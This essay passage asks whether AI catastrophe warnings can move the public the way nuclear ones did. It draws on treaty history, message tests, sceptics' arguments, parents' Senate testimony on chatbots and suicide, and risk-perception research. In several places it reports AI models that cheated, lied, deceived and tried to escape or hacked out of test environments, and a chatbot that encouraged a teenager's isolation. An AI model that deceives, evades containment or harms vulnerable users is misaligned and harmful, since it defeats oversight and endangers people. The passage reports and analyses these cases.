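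In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before they had been used in battle. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the American army was developing another to fit on a rifle. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had campaigned for the ban, said it was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had outlawed a militarily useful weapon before its use in battle.

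People could understand what blinding lasers would do without hearing from blinded soldiers, because anyone can imagine being blind. Armies also gave up little by accepting the ban, since they had many other ways to disable an enemy and could keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distance, even if these sometimes damaged people's eyes. AI companies and their governments would have to give up far more to prevent a harm that is much harder to imagine.

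The ozone treaty is a closer parallel, because it dealt with an invisible danger from a profitable product. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned their use in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries agreed to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the century.

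People who think a disaster is unnecessary can say that governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the basis of a forecast, before anyone could name a person killed by damage to the ozone layer. Their opponents can say that the ozone hole over Antarctica was the disaster. The negotiators worked mainly from forecasts, because scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole. Proof came within weeks of the signing, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main gases. So a forecast was enough for a partial cut, and governments went further once scientists had measured the ozone loss and proved its cause.

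The Montreal treaty also dealt with the problem that worries Russell's executive by restricting trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to sign. But a few chemical companies made most of the gases and expected to sell substitutes, while AI companies have no safer product to sell in place of their most powerful models.

### The facts in dispute

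Much of the disagreement is about how AI would become dangerous. If AI systems can do serious harm for years while people can still shut them down, some disasters will probably come before a catastrophe, giving governments a chance to learn from them. If systems go from manageable to unstoppable quickly, there may be no such chance. *If Anyone Builds It* expects no gradual build-up and observes that primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not get a tenth of the way to the moon, though this is only an analogy. People could also use weaker systems to kill on a large scale, however quickly the stronger ones arrive.

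People also disagree about why leaders have done so little. If leaders don't believe AI is dangerous, either a disaster or a good argument might persuade them. If they do but fear their rivals more, they need an agreement that binds those rivals, and a disaster could make them race harder. One sign of which explanation is right would be whether leaders who say AI could kill everyone support binding limits before their competitors do. The executive in Russell's account wanted a government to act first.

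The nearest thing so far to Franck's demonstration on an island is a set of laboratory tests in which AI models cheated, lied and tried to escape from the computers that held them. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the world's response as "a collective shrug". People who think a disaster is necessary can cite this response as proof, but others can reply that most people have never heard of the tests, which took place in artificial conditions. To find out who is right, researchers could describe the tests to people who have not heard of them and see whether they then want limits on AI.

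## The view that AI warnings should rest on harms people already know

The death of Adam Raine got a great deal of public attention, unlike the laboratory tests in which AI models lied and tried to escape. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company that August. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose only when the press reported on chatbots and suicide.

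People who want warnings to start from harms like this one disagree about how seriously to take the risk of catastrophe. Some fear it but think that talking about it does not move the public. Others think the risk is speculative, and that comparing AI with the bomb makes it look like established fact.

### Why campaigners would talk about jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they want the public to demand rules to prevent it. They argue that extinction warnings fail for psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* make a takeover look like a story about killer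 robots.

Nuclear extinction, like AI catastrophe, had never happened, yet *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear attack, influenced public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities by then, that schoolchildren knew the pictures, and that millions of people still remembered the firebombed cities of Europe and Asia. This explains the fear of German or Japanese viewers better than that of American viewers, most of whom had never seen a bombed city. In August 1945, little more than a map and a population figure had been enough to frighten Americans.

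The paper's best evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest, and they came last or second to last in most groups of the population.

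Respondents had to choose between messages, so the test shows which messages they preferred, not whether any respondent would have signed a petition. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message's low score also doesn't mean that people dismiss the danger it describes. In several polls, about 60 per cent said they were concerned about losing control of AI, close to the 57 per cent who worried about jobs in a five-country survey. But when asked to name important problems, people put AI well below war, unemployment and climate change.

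Familiarity cannot explain the whole ranking. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, although both problems are familiar to everyone. One message, written as a personal story, described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and it lowered the average for mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction landed in the middle. They also warned of catastrophe, but of a kind that has a precedent, so we would expect this score if warnings work better when people can connect them to past experience. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about world security probably raised it.

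They would therefore lead with jobs, and with what chatbots do to children and relationships. They expect this to help with catastrophe too, because the remedies overlap. To protect teenagers, a government might require safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and it could then use the same powers against larger dangers. They compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. A campaign need not drop extinction altogether, since Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) favoured a message that moves from current harms to future ones.

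### A known weapon and a forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the danger itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when nobody knows whether it is really zero but research might settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and better measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement made today can reveal what leaders will decide in ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor class nuclear war as a real risk and catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers'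 or users' intentions, as a speculative one.

In a famous thought experiment about misalignment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned if it stole them, long before anyone trusted it with something important. Events since then have made this answer less reassuring. By the summer of 2026, campaigners could cite an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment and hacked into other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could still call that an engineering failure to be fixed, which is how they describe the deception researchers had already seen in leading models.

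Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier attacked estimates of AI extinction risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, as car insurers do, or from a trustworthy model of how the thing works. Astronomers have both for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts let them estimate how often large ones occur. Forecasters have neither for AI extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median professional forecaster at 0.38 per cent, after months of trying to persuade one another. Track records do not help much with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take about a hundred million forecasts to tell a perfect forecaster from one who never gives any event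 less than a 1 per cent chance.

This is a strong reason not to base a law on a particular percentage, but a weaker reason to reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Physicists could calculate before 1945 that a bomb would work, but the planners of Castle Bravo badly underestimated both the explosion and its fallout. Nobody can calculate the odds of the next nuclear war from past ones either. The comparison fails on whether the danger is possible at all, because the New Mexico test proved that such a weapon could exist, whereas experts still disagree about whether people could lose control of an AI for good.

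In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs a stronger justification for restricting people over harms it expects than over harms that have already happened. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly, but they were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. So they would focus on protecting hospitals and power grids and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

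The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can set "speculative" risks aside as low priority. The asteroid example also supports this side. Astronomers who saw a 2 per cent chance of an impact kept measuring until they could rule it out, and nobody proposed waiting for it to cause harm first. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research to reduce the uncertainty. The two sides differ over what governments should do if AI becomes much more powerful before the research is finished.

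Other critics think talk of extinction is itself harmful. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, writes that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. If he means that such talk distracts people, an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi is evidence against him, since warnings of extinction did not make participants less worried about present harms. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry, though Stuart Russell, who also warns of extinction, is a university professor and wants governments to stop the companies. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* focuses more on the nuclear comparison, arguing that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

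*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, and compared optimists with pessimists. About two-thirds of their basic disagreements about extinction concerned forecasts or causes, such as whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and only 19 per cent concerned present facts. Podcast guests are not a cross-section of experts, but the result implies that more stories of present harm would not resolve most of this disagreement. Failures like the OpenAI escape are more relevant evidence. The sceptics' case will look better if such failures become rarer as models improve and people keep containing them, and worse if they become more frequent and harder to detect despite companies' attempts to train them away.

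### Three parents in the Senate

On 16 September 2025, three parents testified to a Senate subcommittee about chatbots. Matthew Raine spoke about his son Adam. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died after long use of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. A mother testifying as Jane Doe said her son began to injure himself after using the same service. "The goal was never safety," Garcia said. "It was to win a race for profit" (quoted in CADE's *Parents tell Congress AI chatbots put children at risk*).

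Raine's *Written Testimony* (2025) begins with the life of his son Adam, who he said "could be anyone's child". Adam read a lot, practised Thai boxing and played so many pranks that his friends at first thought the news of his death was another one. His parents searched his phone expecting to find bullying, but found that ChatGPT, which they had thought of as a study tool, had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. When Adam said that he was close only to the chatbot and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see".

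This testimony is the closest thing AI has to that of the hibakusha, and it has one advantage in persuading people, because a parent watching the hearing probably had a teenager with a phone, while Americans who read Hersey in 1946 had to imagine themselves in an enemy city. But nobody doubted what had burned the people of Hiroshima, whereas OpenAI has denied in court that it is responsible for Adam's death. The saved conversations are a more exact record than any survivor's memory, but they cannot show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

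Raine also quoted an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Altman got this figure by assuming that about a tenth of the people who kill themselves use ChatGPT, as about a tenth of the world does. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed.

The survivors of 1945 also described what they wanted to prevent. The parents described the death or injury of one child at a time, which is terrible but is not what people mean by an AI catastrophe. None of them asked the Senate to act on AI catastrophe. The Raines asked only that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

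### What followed

Part of the official response had begun before the hearing. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had just opened an inquiry into how seven companies build, test and make money from their chatbots. California's legislature had already passed a bill on companion chatbots that Garcia supported, and the governor signed it in October. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

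OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September. Answering senators' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) cited a Washington Post columnist who had bypassed them within minutes. In late October Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s having open-ended conversations with its characters. The same week Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children.

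The deaths, the lawsuits and the parents' campaigning clearly got results quickly. Within about two months of the Raines' lawsuit, two companies had changed their products and a state had a new law. The hearing's own contribution is harder to see, since the inquiry and the California bill came first and the companies were also facing lawsuits.

### Would rules for chatbots lead any further?

People who mainly fear losing control of AI can reply that a company could obey all of these rules and still build a system that nobody can shut down. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign about present harms could stall at parental controls or age limits, which would calm the public without giving governments any wider power over AI. Companies might also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

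The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests dealt with fallout, the harm people knew about, but left the larger danger of nuclear war in place. Thalidomide is a better precedent for the campaigners, because Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill waiting and Congress went further than the scandal required.

Raine's testimony is also connected to the larger danger. He told the senators that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to release it before a Google product. Russell's executive described the same pressure. A law that let inspectors delay a release would help with both problems, but the inspectors would need to look for both, because a test of how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager reveals little about whether a model would resist being shut down.

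Lawsuits could also have affected companies that don't make chatbots. If a court had held Character.AI liable for Sewell Setzer's death, every company whose AI might hurt someone would have had to take notice. But Character.AI and Google, which the family also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle, so that case will not produce a verdict.

The case for the practical strategy would be stronger if lawmakers who took up AI because of these children went on to back safety tests for the most powerful models, or wrote such tests into a law on chatbots. It would be weaker if their interest, and the public's, faded once age limits for children were in place. Public opinion could give an earlier indication. If people who hear Raine's testimony become more supportive of age limits for chatbots but not of limits on the most powerful models, his story has warned them only about chatbots. The October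 2025 message test cannot show which happens, because participants chose between messages and were not asked what they wanted governments to do.

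## Experience against description in judging rare disasters

Nearly everyone who hears Matthew Raine's account of his son's death hears about something that happened to another family. Americans who read Hersey in 1946 were in much the same position. Psychologists define "experience" and "description" more strictly than people who compare the bomb with AI, and some of their best-known findings imply that description should make people fear a rare disaster more than experience does. Yet people who make the comparison often say that the nuclear warnings worked better because nuclear fear rests on experience and AI fear only on description.

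### Dread and the unknown

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein studied how people judge hazards in the 1970s, when nuclear power was too new to have accident statistics like those for cars. They asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. The professionals put nuclear power twentieth. The League members and the students put it first, even though they thought it killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, because they were worried about a year with a disaster.

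The participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily and whether it kills many at once. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarises a later study of 81 hazards, in which most such ratings reduced to two scores. The dread score is high for hazards that people consider uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The unknown score is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power had the highest dread scores. People fear dread risks more than their death tolls alone would predict. They wanted the strictest regulation for the hazards they dreaded most, and the unknown score mattered much less to how much regulation they wanted.

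The volunteers who ranked nuclear power first did so before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so they can't have been thinking of a famous disaster at an American power station. The bomb is the most likely source of their dread, as Weart would expect, but the technology's newness may also play a part. *A data-driven modeling of public acceptance for fusion energy* found that people rated fusion, which no commercial power station yet uses, as riskier than existing nuclear energy (average scores of 1.53 and 1.32). The researchers attribute the gap to unfamiliarity. But fusion also shares a name and some physics with the hydrogen bomb, so the result does not show that people would dread a new technology with no link to something they already fear.

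Where AI falls on Slovic's map depends on what researchers ask people to picture. In April 2025, in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues had 300 Italian workers rate seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing and password theft. Generative AI was the only one that scored high on both dread and the unknown. Yet the workers rated it and ordinary internet browsing as the least risky of the seven.

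Those answers conflict less than they seem to. For every hazard, ratings of overall risk rose with dread but had little to do with how unknown the hazard seemed, and even the worst hazard got only a moderate dread rating. The questionnaire also described AI as software that produces text, images and videos, with ChatGPT as an example, so the workers were comparing a chatbot with having their bank details stolen. Anyone who believed in an AI takeover should rate it near nuclear war on the dread scale, because it would be uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Slovic's method does not measure that belief, because people rating nuclear weapons already knew they existed.

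*Public health crisis as a stress test* applied the nine standard ratings to COVID, mpox and their vaccines, and found that Americans' answers did not always fall into the usual two scores, dread and the unknown.

### What comes easily to mind

In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names. Some heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard those of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked whether the list had more men or women, 80 of 99 people chose the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group. Other listeners recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names but only about 8 of the other 20. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit they called availability.

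The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer applied similar reasoning to the attacks of September 2001, after which many Americans drove instead of flying. He compared road deaths with those of the previous five years and estimated that about 350 more people than usual died in the last three months of 2001. He later put the figure for the first twelve months at about 1,500, about six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four planes. He blamed dread, since a hijacking kills many people at once and car crashes kill them a few at a time. But television also showed the attacks constantly, so the effects of dread and availability can't be separated in this case.

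Gigerenzer's estimate of the road deaths caused by people avoiding planes after the September 11 attacks is open to question. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found no unusual national rise in driving, but they did find more fatal accidents in the Northeast, where more of the drivers involved had been drinking or taking drugs. Stress may therefore have caused some of the deaths that Gigerenzer attributed to avoiding planes. If he is even partly right, though, many people changed their behaviour because of a disaster they had only watched on a screen.

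If people judged extinction risks only by how easily examples come to mind, they should choose nuclear war far more often than AI, and in 2023 they did. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites a YouGov survey in which Americans could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war got 55 per cent, climate change 38 per cent and AI or robots about 17 per cent. The Existential Risk Observatory tests what comes to mind more strictly by asking people to write down, without a list, three events that could cause extinction within a century. In its latest American survey, 34 per cent named AI or something like it. The questions differed, so the figures do not measure a trend. But a third of Americans thought of AI unprompted, although no AI disaster has killed people on a large scale, so news coverage, films and warnings can evidently supply examples too.

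### Told the odds, or left to find them

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reported an experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, with each point worth two cents. The gamble was slightly worse, because its expected loss was 3.2 points.

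In one experiment, some students read the odds, and 36 per cent of them gambled. The others had two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see what each produced before choosing one to play for money. Of these students, 72 per cent gambled. This difference is called the description–experience gap. People who read the odds act as if a rare event is more likely than it is, while people who learn from their own trials act as if it is less likely than it is.

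The main reason is that the students pressed the buttons so few times. Across the study's six problems, they typically made about 15 presses per problem, roughly seven on each button. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9 multiplied by itself seven times) of never seeing the loss of 32. Twelve of the 25 students in the button group saw the loss on fewer than one in ten presses of the risky button, and all twelve gambled. Six of the other 13 gambled. Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

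Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 such choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, but it was about 20 points when one option was safe, as in the example above, and almost disappeared when both were risky. Small samples were again the main cause. When people decided for themselves when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36 per cent of trials.

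*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a long argument over whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. If they do, a student who never drew the loss is unaware of it rather than underrating it. Wulff and colleagues found that a gap between experience and description remained even when the samples closely matched the true odds, so small samples seem to explain most but not all of it. The argument hardly matters for nuclear war or an AI takeover, because nobody will ever have an adequate sample.

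A stronger reservation is that the experiments, in which someone might lose 64 cents, are very unlike a catastrophe. Olschewski et al. (2023) point out in *The future of decisions from experience* that researchers have mostly studied people choosing repeatedly between two options on the basis of numbers. Hertwig and colleagues offer a more lifelike case in childhood vaccination. Parents who look up one common vaccine read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor knows the same figures but has also vaccinated many children and seen almost nothing go wrong. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why the parent worries more than the doctor.

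### Quiet years

The doctor's calm is reasonable, because she has seen many patients and the complications are mild or very rare. Experience is a much worse guide to a disaster that happens once and affects everyone.

If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before, the chance of going 40 years without it is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. Someone aged 40 has therefore probably never seen it, and if they judge only by what they have seen, they will conclude that it doesn't happen. Over 80 years, however, the chance that it happens at least once is about 55 per cent.

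People can learn about house fires from their neighbours' bad luck, but not about nuclear war, because everyone on earth lives through the same years with the same result. Eight billion people share a single sample, which was 81 years long by August 2026. The table gives the chance of getting through those 81 years without a nuclear war, for different levels of average annual risk.

| Chance of the disaster each year | No disaster in 40 years | No disaster in 81 years |
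|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 92% |
| 1% | 67% | 44% |
| 3% | 30% | 8% |
| 5% | 13% | 2% |

The absence of nuclear attacks since Nagasaki is good evidence that the yearly chance of one has not averaged 5 per cent, but poor evidence for choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Someone who thought those two rates equally plausible in 1945 should now favour the lower one by only about two to one, even though nuclear war within a lifetime is likely at 1 per cent a year and improbable at 0.1 per cent.

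Decades without nuclear use also count as experience in the psychologists' sense, and they should reduce fear. A careful person would become somewhat less afraid, and someone who went by feeling would probably become much less afraid than the record justifies. This roughly predicts the lull in American concern after 1963, but not the fear of the early 1980s, when more than 35 years had passed without nuclear use. The change was in what people were hearing about missiles and Reagan.

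The same years may also have strengthened restraint. Sagan argues that non-use is a tradition, and that leaders have more to lose by breaking it the longer it lasts. The public could then become less afraid of the bomb while governments became more reluctant to use it, so falling fear is not necessarily a sign of rising danger.

### One victim and a hundred thousand

Psychic numbing affects both testimony about past disasters and forecasts of future ones. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* connects it with a curve, from Kahneman and Tversky's work on risk, that is steep at first and then flattens. People react strongly to the first deaths and less to each further thousand.

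The researchers tested this with two versions of their Iran story. In the first, a nuclear strike would cut expected American deaths from 8,000 to none, and in the second, from 20,000 to 12,000. The strike saved 8,000 soldiers either way, but fewer people supported it in the second version. If, for example, feeling grew with the square root of the number of dead, saving the 8,000 would feel nearly three times as valuable in the first version as in the second.

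People often respond more strongly to one named victim than to statistics about many. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so learning the scale of the problem seems to have reduced their concern for her.

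That experiment has influenced a great deal of advice to charities, but its result may not hold up. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated it with about a thousand people and found no difference in giving between the named child and the statistics. Their participants were giving imaginary money, which is easier to part with and could have hidden a real effect. But an earlier review of many such studies also found that naming a victim makes only a small difference on average.

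Koch and Wells's descriptions of what bombs do to civilians roughly halved approval of a president's nuclear strike without following any identified person. It would therefore be unwise to attribute the response to Hersey's six survivors, or to Adam Raine, mainly to their being named. Detail about the injuries may produce much of the effect that people usually credit to the individual.

### Testimony and forecast

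Strictly speaking, hardly anyone has experienced nuclear war. The hibakusha have, but most of them lived through one bombing, which is a single sample. Everyone else knows Hiroshima through descriptions of other people's experience, whether from reading, pictures or survivors' talks. Nearly everyone therefore knows both nuclear war and AI catastrophe only by description, so the description–experience gap can't explain why people would respond differently to them. Taken literally, the gap even predicts that people would give an AI catastrophe more weight than its probability warrants.

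That prediction assumes that people believe the disaster can happen and know its odds. In the experiments, a student who read that there was a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 points had no reason to doubt that the loss existed, because the experimenter had set up the game. Someone who read about Hiroshima could be just as sure that a bomb can destroy a city. But a person who hears that AI might kill everyone has to decide whether it can happen at all before the odds mean anything. There are also no agreed odds. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was about 15 per cent.

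Testimony about a real event differs more sharply from a forecast. A sceptic could compare Terumi Tanaka's account of finding his aunt's body in Nagasaki with photographs, hospital records and the accounts of survivors who had never met him. A sceptic of Geoffrey Hinton's forecast of an AI catastrophe can examine his reasoning and check how his earlier forecasts turned out, but cannot inspect an event that has not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor object to extinction estimates largely for this reason.

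Warnings about nuclear weapons and AI both mix experience with description. Warnings of a full-scale nuclear war are forecasts, though they start from the destruction of two cities. Warnings about AI draw on some testimony, from parents such as Raine and from researchers who have watched models deceive people in tests, but there is no testimony about the loss of control that the most worried people predict.

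Testimony makes it easier for people to accept that a harm is possible, but it does not guarantee that they will worry about it. A year after Hiroshima, nearly every American had heard of the bomb, yet half were not worried about it. Attitudes to AI in 2026 are similar, even without a precedent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. It is easy to say "likely" to a pollster, and some of the 27 per cent may not have meant much by it. Those who did mean it already accept that the harm is possible, so if they don't treat AI as a priority, it must be for some other reason.

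People have plenty of direct experience of AI, and *Who fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?* found less fear among those who used generative tools more and knew them better. Experience may reassure people, or frightened people may avoid chatbots. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found many studies of what people think about AI's risks but little systematic research on how they form those views. Familiarity also has limits, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' opinion of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in daily life.

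Like the 81 years without nuclear use, thousands of harmless conversations with a chatbot are some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence. Those years involved the same kind of weapons that people fear, whereas the forecasts of AI catastrophe concern more capable systems that would act with much less supervision. Someone who feels safe because ChatGPT has always behaved well is judging those systems by experience with a different kind.

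## Does a smaller harm make people fear a larger one?

Harmless conversations with a chatbot may reassure people about far more capable systems. People who expect a warning shot to bring action on AI assume that a limited disaster would do the opposite and make the public and governments afraid of a complete one. Researchers have studied similar questions by asking whether people who live through a flood or a fire worry more about climate change, and what people do after a hurricane misses them. In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of reporters, and one reporter thought the tests left Americans less frightened.

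### Floods, fires and a warming planet

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) tried to explain why the public worried so much less about global warming than climate scientists did. She argued that people act on a risk when they feel worried, that statistics produce little worry, and that few people had yet personally suffered from warming. Even farmers and fishermen might not notice enough change from one year to the next to become alarmed. She also expected people to give the most weight to recent events, as the students pressing buttons did, and so to neglect the risk of a rare disaster for years and then overreact just after one happened. Weber expected mounting damage to be "an extremely effective teacher", though perhaps too late.

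She added in a footnote that a serious hurricane or coastal flood would raise alarm about global warming only if the public connected the two. Much of the later research has been about whether people make that connection.

*How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers. In 32 of them, researchers asked people whether they had experienced unusual weather or the effects of climate change, and in 27 of those, the people who said yes were more concerned about the climate or more convinced that it was changing. Studies that used weather records had mixed results. Some found that people were slightly more likely to believe in global warming after a hot week, but the effect soon faded. The largest American study, with 348,500 respondents, found a small but robust rise in worry in states with higher average temperatures. Several British studies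 linked floods to climate concern, but a flood in Boulder, Colorado, and a drought in the American Midwest made no difference.

Self-reports give stronger results partly because belief affects what people notice and remember. Howe and colleagues found that people who already worried about global warming were more likely to think they had experienced it. People's impressions of the weather can be fairly accurate, though. Norwegians' impressions of a season's temperature and rainfall matched the measurements fairly well, with some bias. Still, not all of the link between reported experience and concern is the effect of experience.

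In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) compared records of Californian fires with votes instead of using self-reports. Fires struck different places at different times, which helped them separate the effect of a fire from lasting differences between neighbourhoods. They looked at four ballot measures that would cost money. One, in 2006, proposed spending $4 billion on clean energy, funded by a tax on the state's oil producers, according to the paper's appendix.

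Support for these measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire, but hardly at all among those more than 15 kilometres away. A rise of that size could decide a close vote, but few voters live that near a fire. Nearly all of the increase came from Democratic areas, and the fires barely changed the vote in Republican areas, where fewer people accept that the climate is changing. People there who lived near a fire may well have become more afraid of fire without becoming more willing to tax oil.

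These results describe areas, so they cannot show which individuals changed their minds. *Baptism by wildfire* (2021) followed up by linking individuals' survey answers to how close they lived to fires and smoke. It left open the possibility that frequent exposure would narrow the gap between the parties.

### Whether people blame the climate

In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) compared how living in a badly hit country and blaming extreme weather on climate change were each related to support for climate policy. They surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries. They asked how much people thought climate change had worsened droughts, floods and other extreme weather where they lived, and how strongly they supported five policies, from protecting forests to taxing fossil fuels. They also estimated the share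 of each country's population that various hazards had hit in recent decades.

People who blamed climate change for the hazards supported climate policies more. For five of the seven hazards, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive than people in less exposed ones. Exposure to wildfires was associated with more support and exposure to heavy rain with less, but neither link held after the researchers accounted for a country's size and its people's belief in climate change.

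The researchers measured exposure by country, so they can't tell whether a given respondent had ever been in a flood. As they acknowledge, support for climate policy could also lead people to blame climate change for extreme weather, rather than the other way round, because someone who already favours a carbon tax has a reason to see climate change in a storm.

Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026) used a finer measure in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, and had their plan approved before collecting any data. In August and September 2025, their American participants, 1,451 after quality checks, chose repeatedly between an option that paid them a larger bonus and one that caused less carbon pollution. The researchers carried out one randomly selected choice per person, using real emission certificates. Each amount stayed hidden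 until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could time how long each person looked at the carbon amounts and at the money. They then checked official records for storms, floods, fires and heatwaves in each person's county over the previous 30 days.

Democrats looked at the carbon figures for longer than Republicans did and had about twice the odds of choosing the cleaner option. Recent extreme weather did not increase overall attention to the figures or change the gap between the parties. People who blamed such weather on climate change paid more attention to the figures and chose the cleaner option more often, even after the researchers controlled for party. Democrats also remembered more extreme weather than Republicans did, although according to the records it had hit the counties of 48 per cent of the Republicans and 43 per cent of the Democrats.

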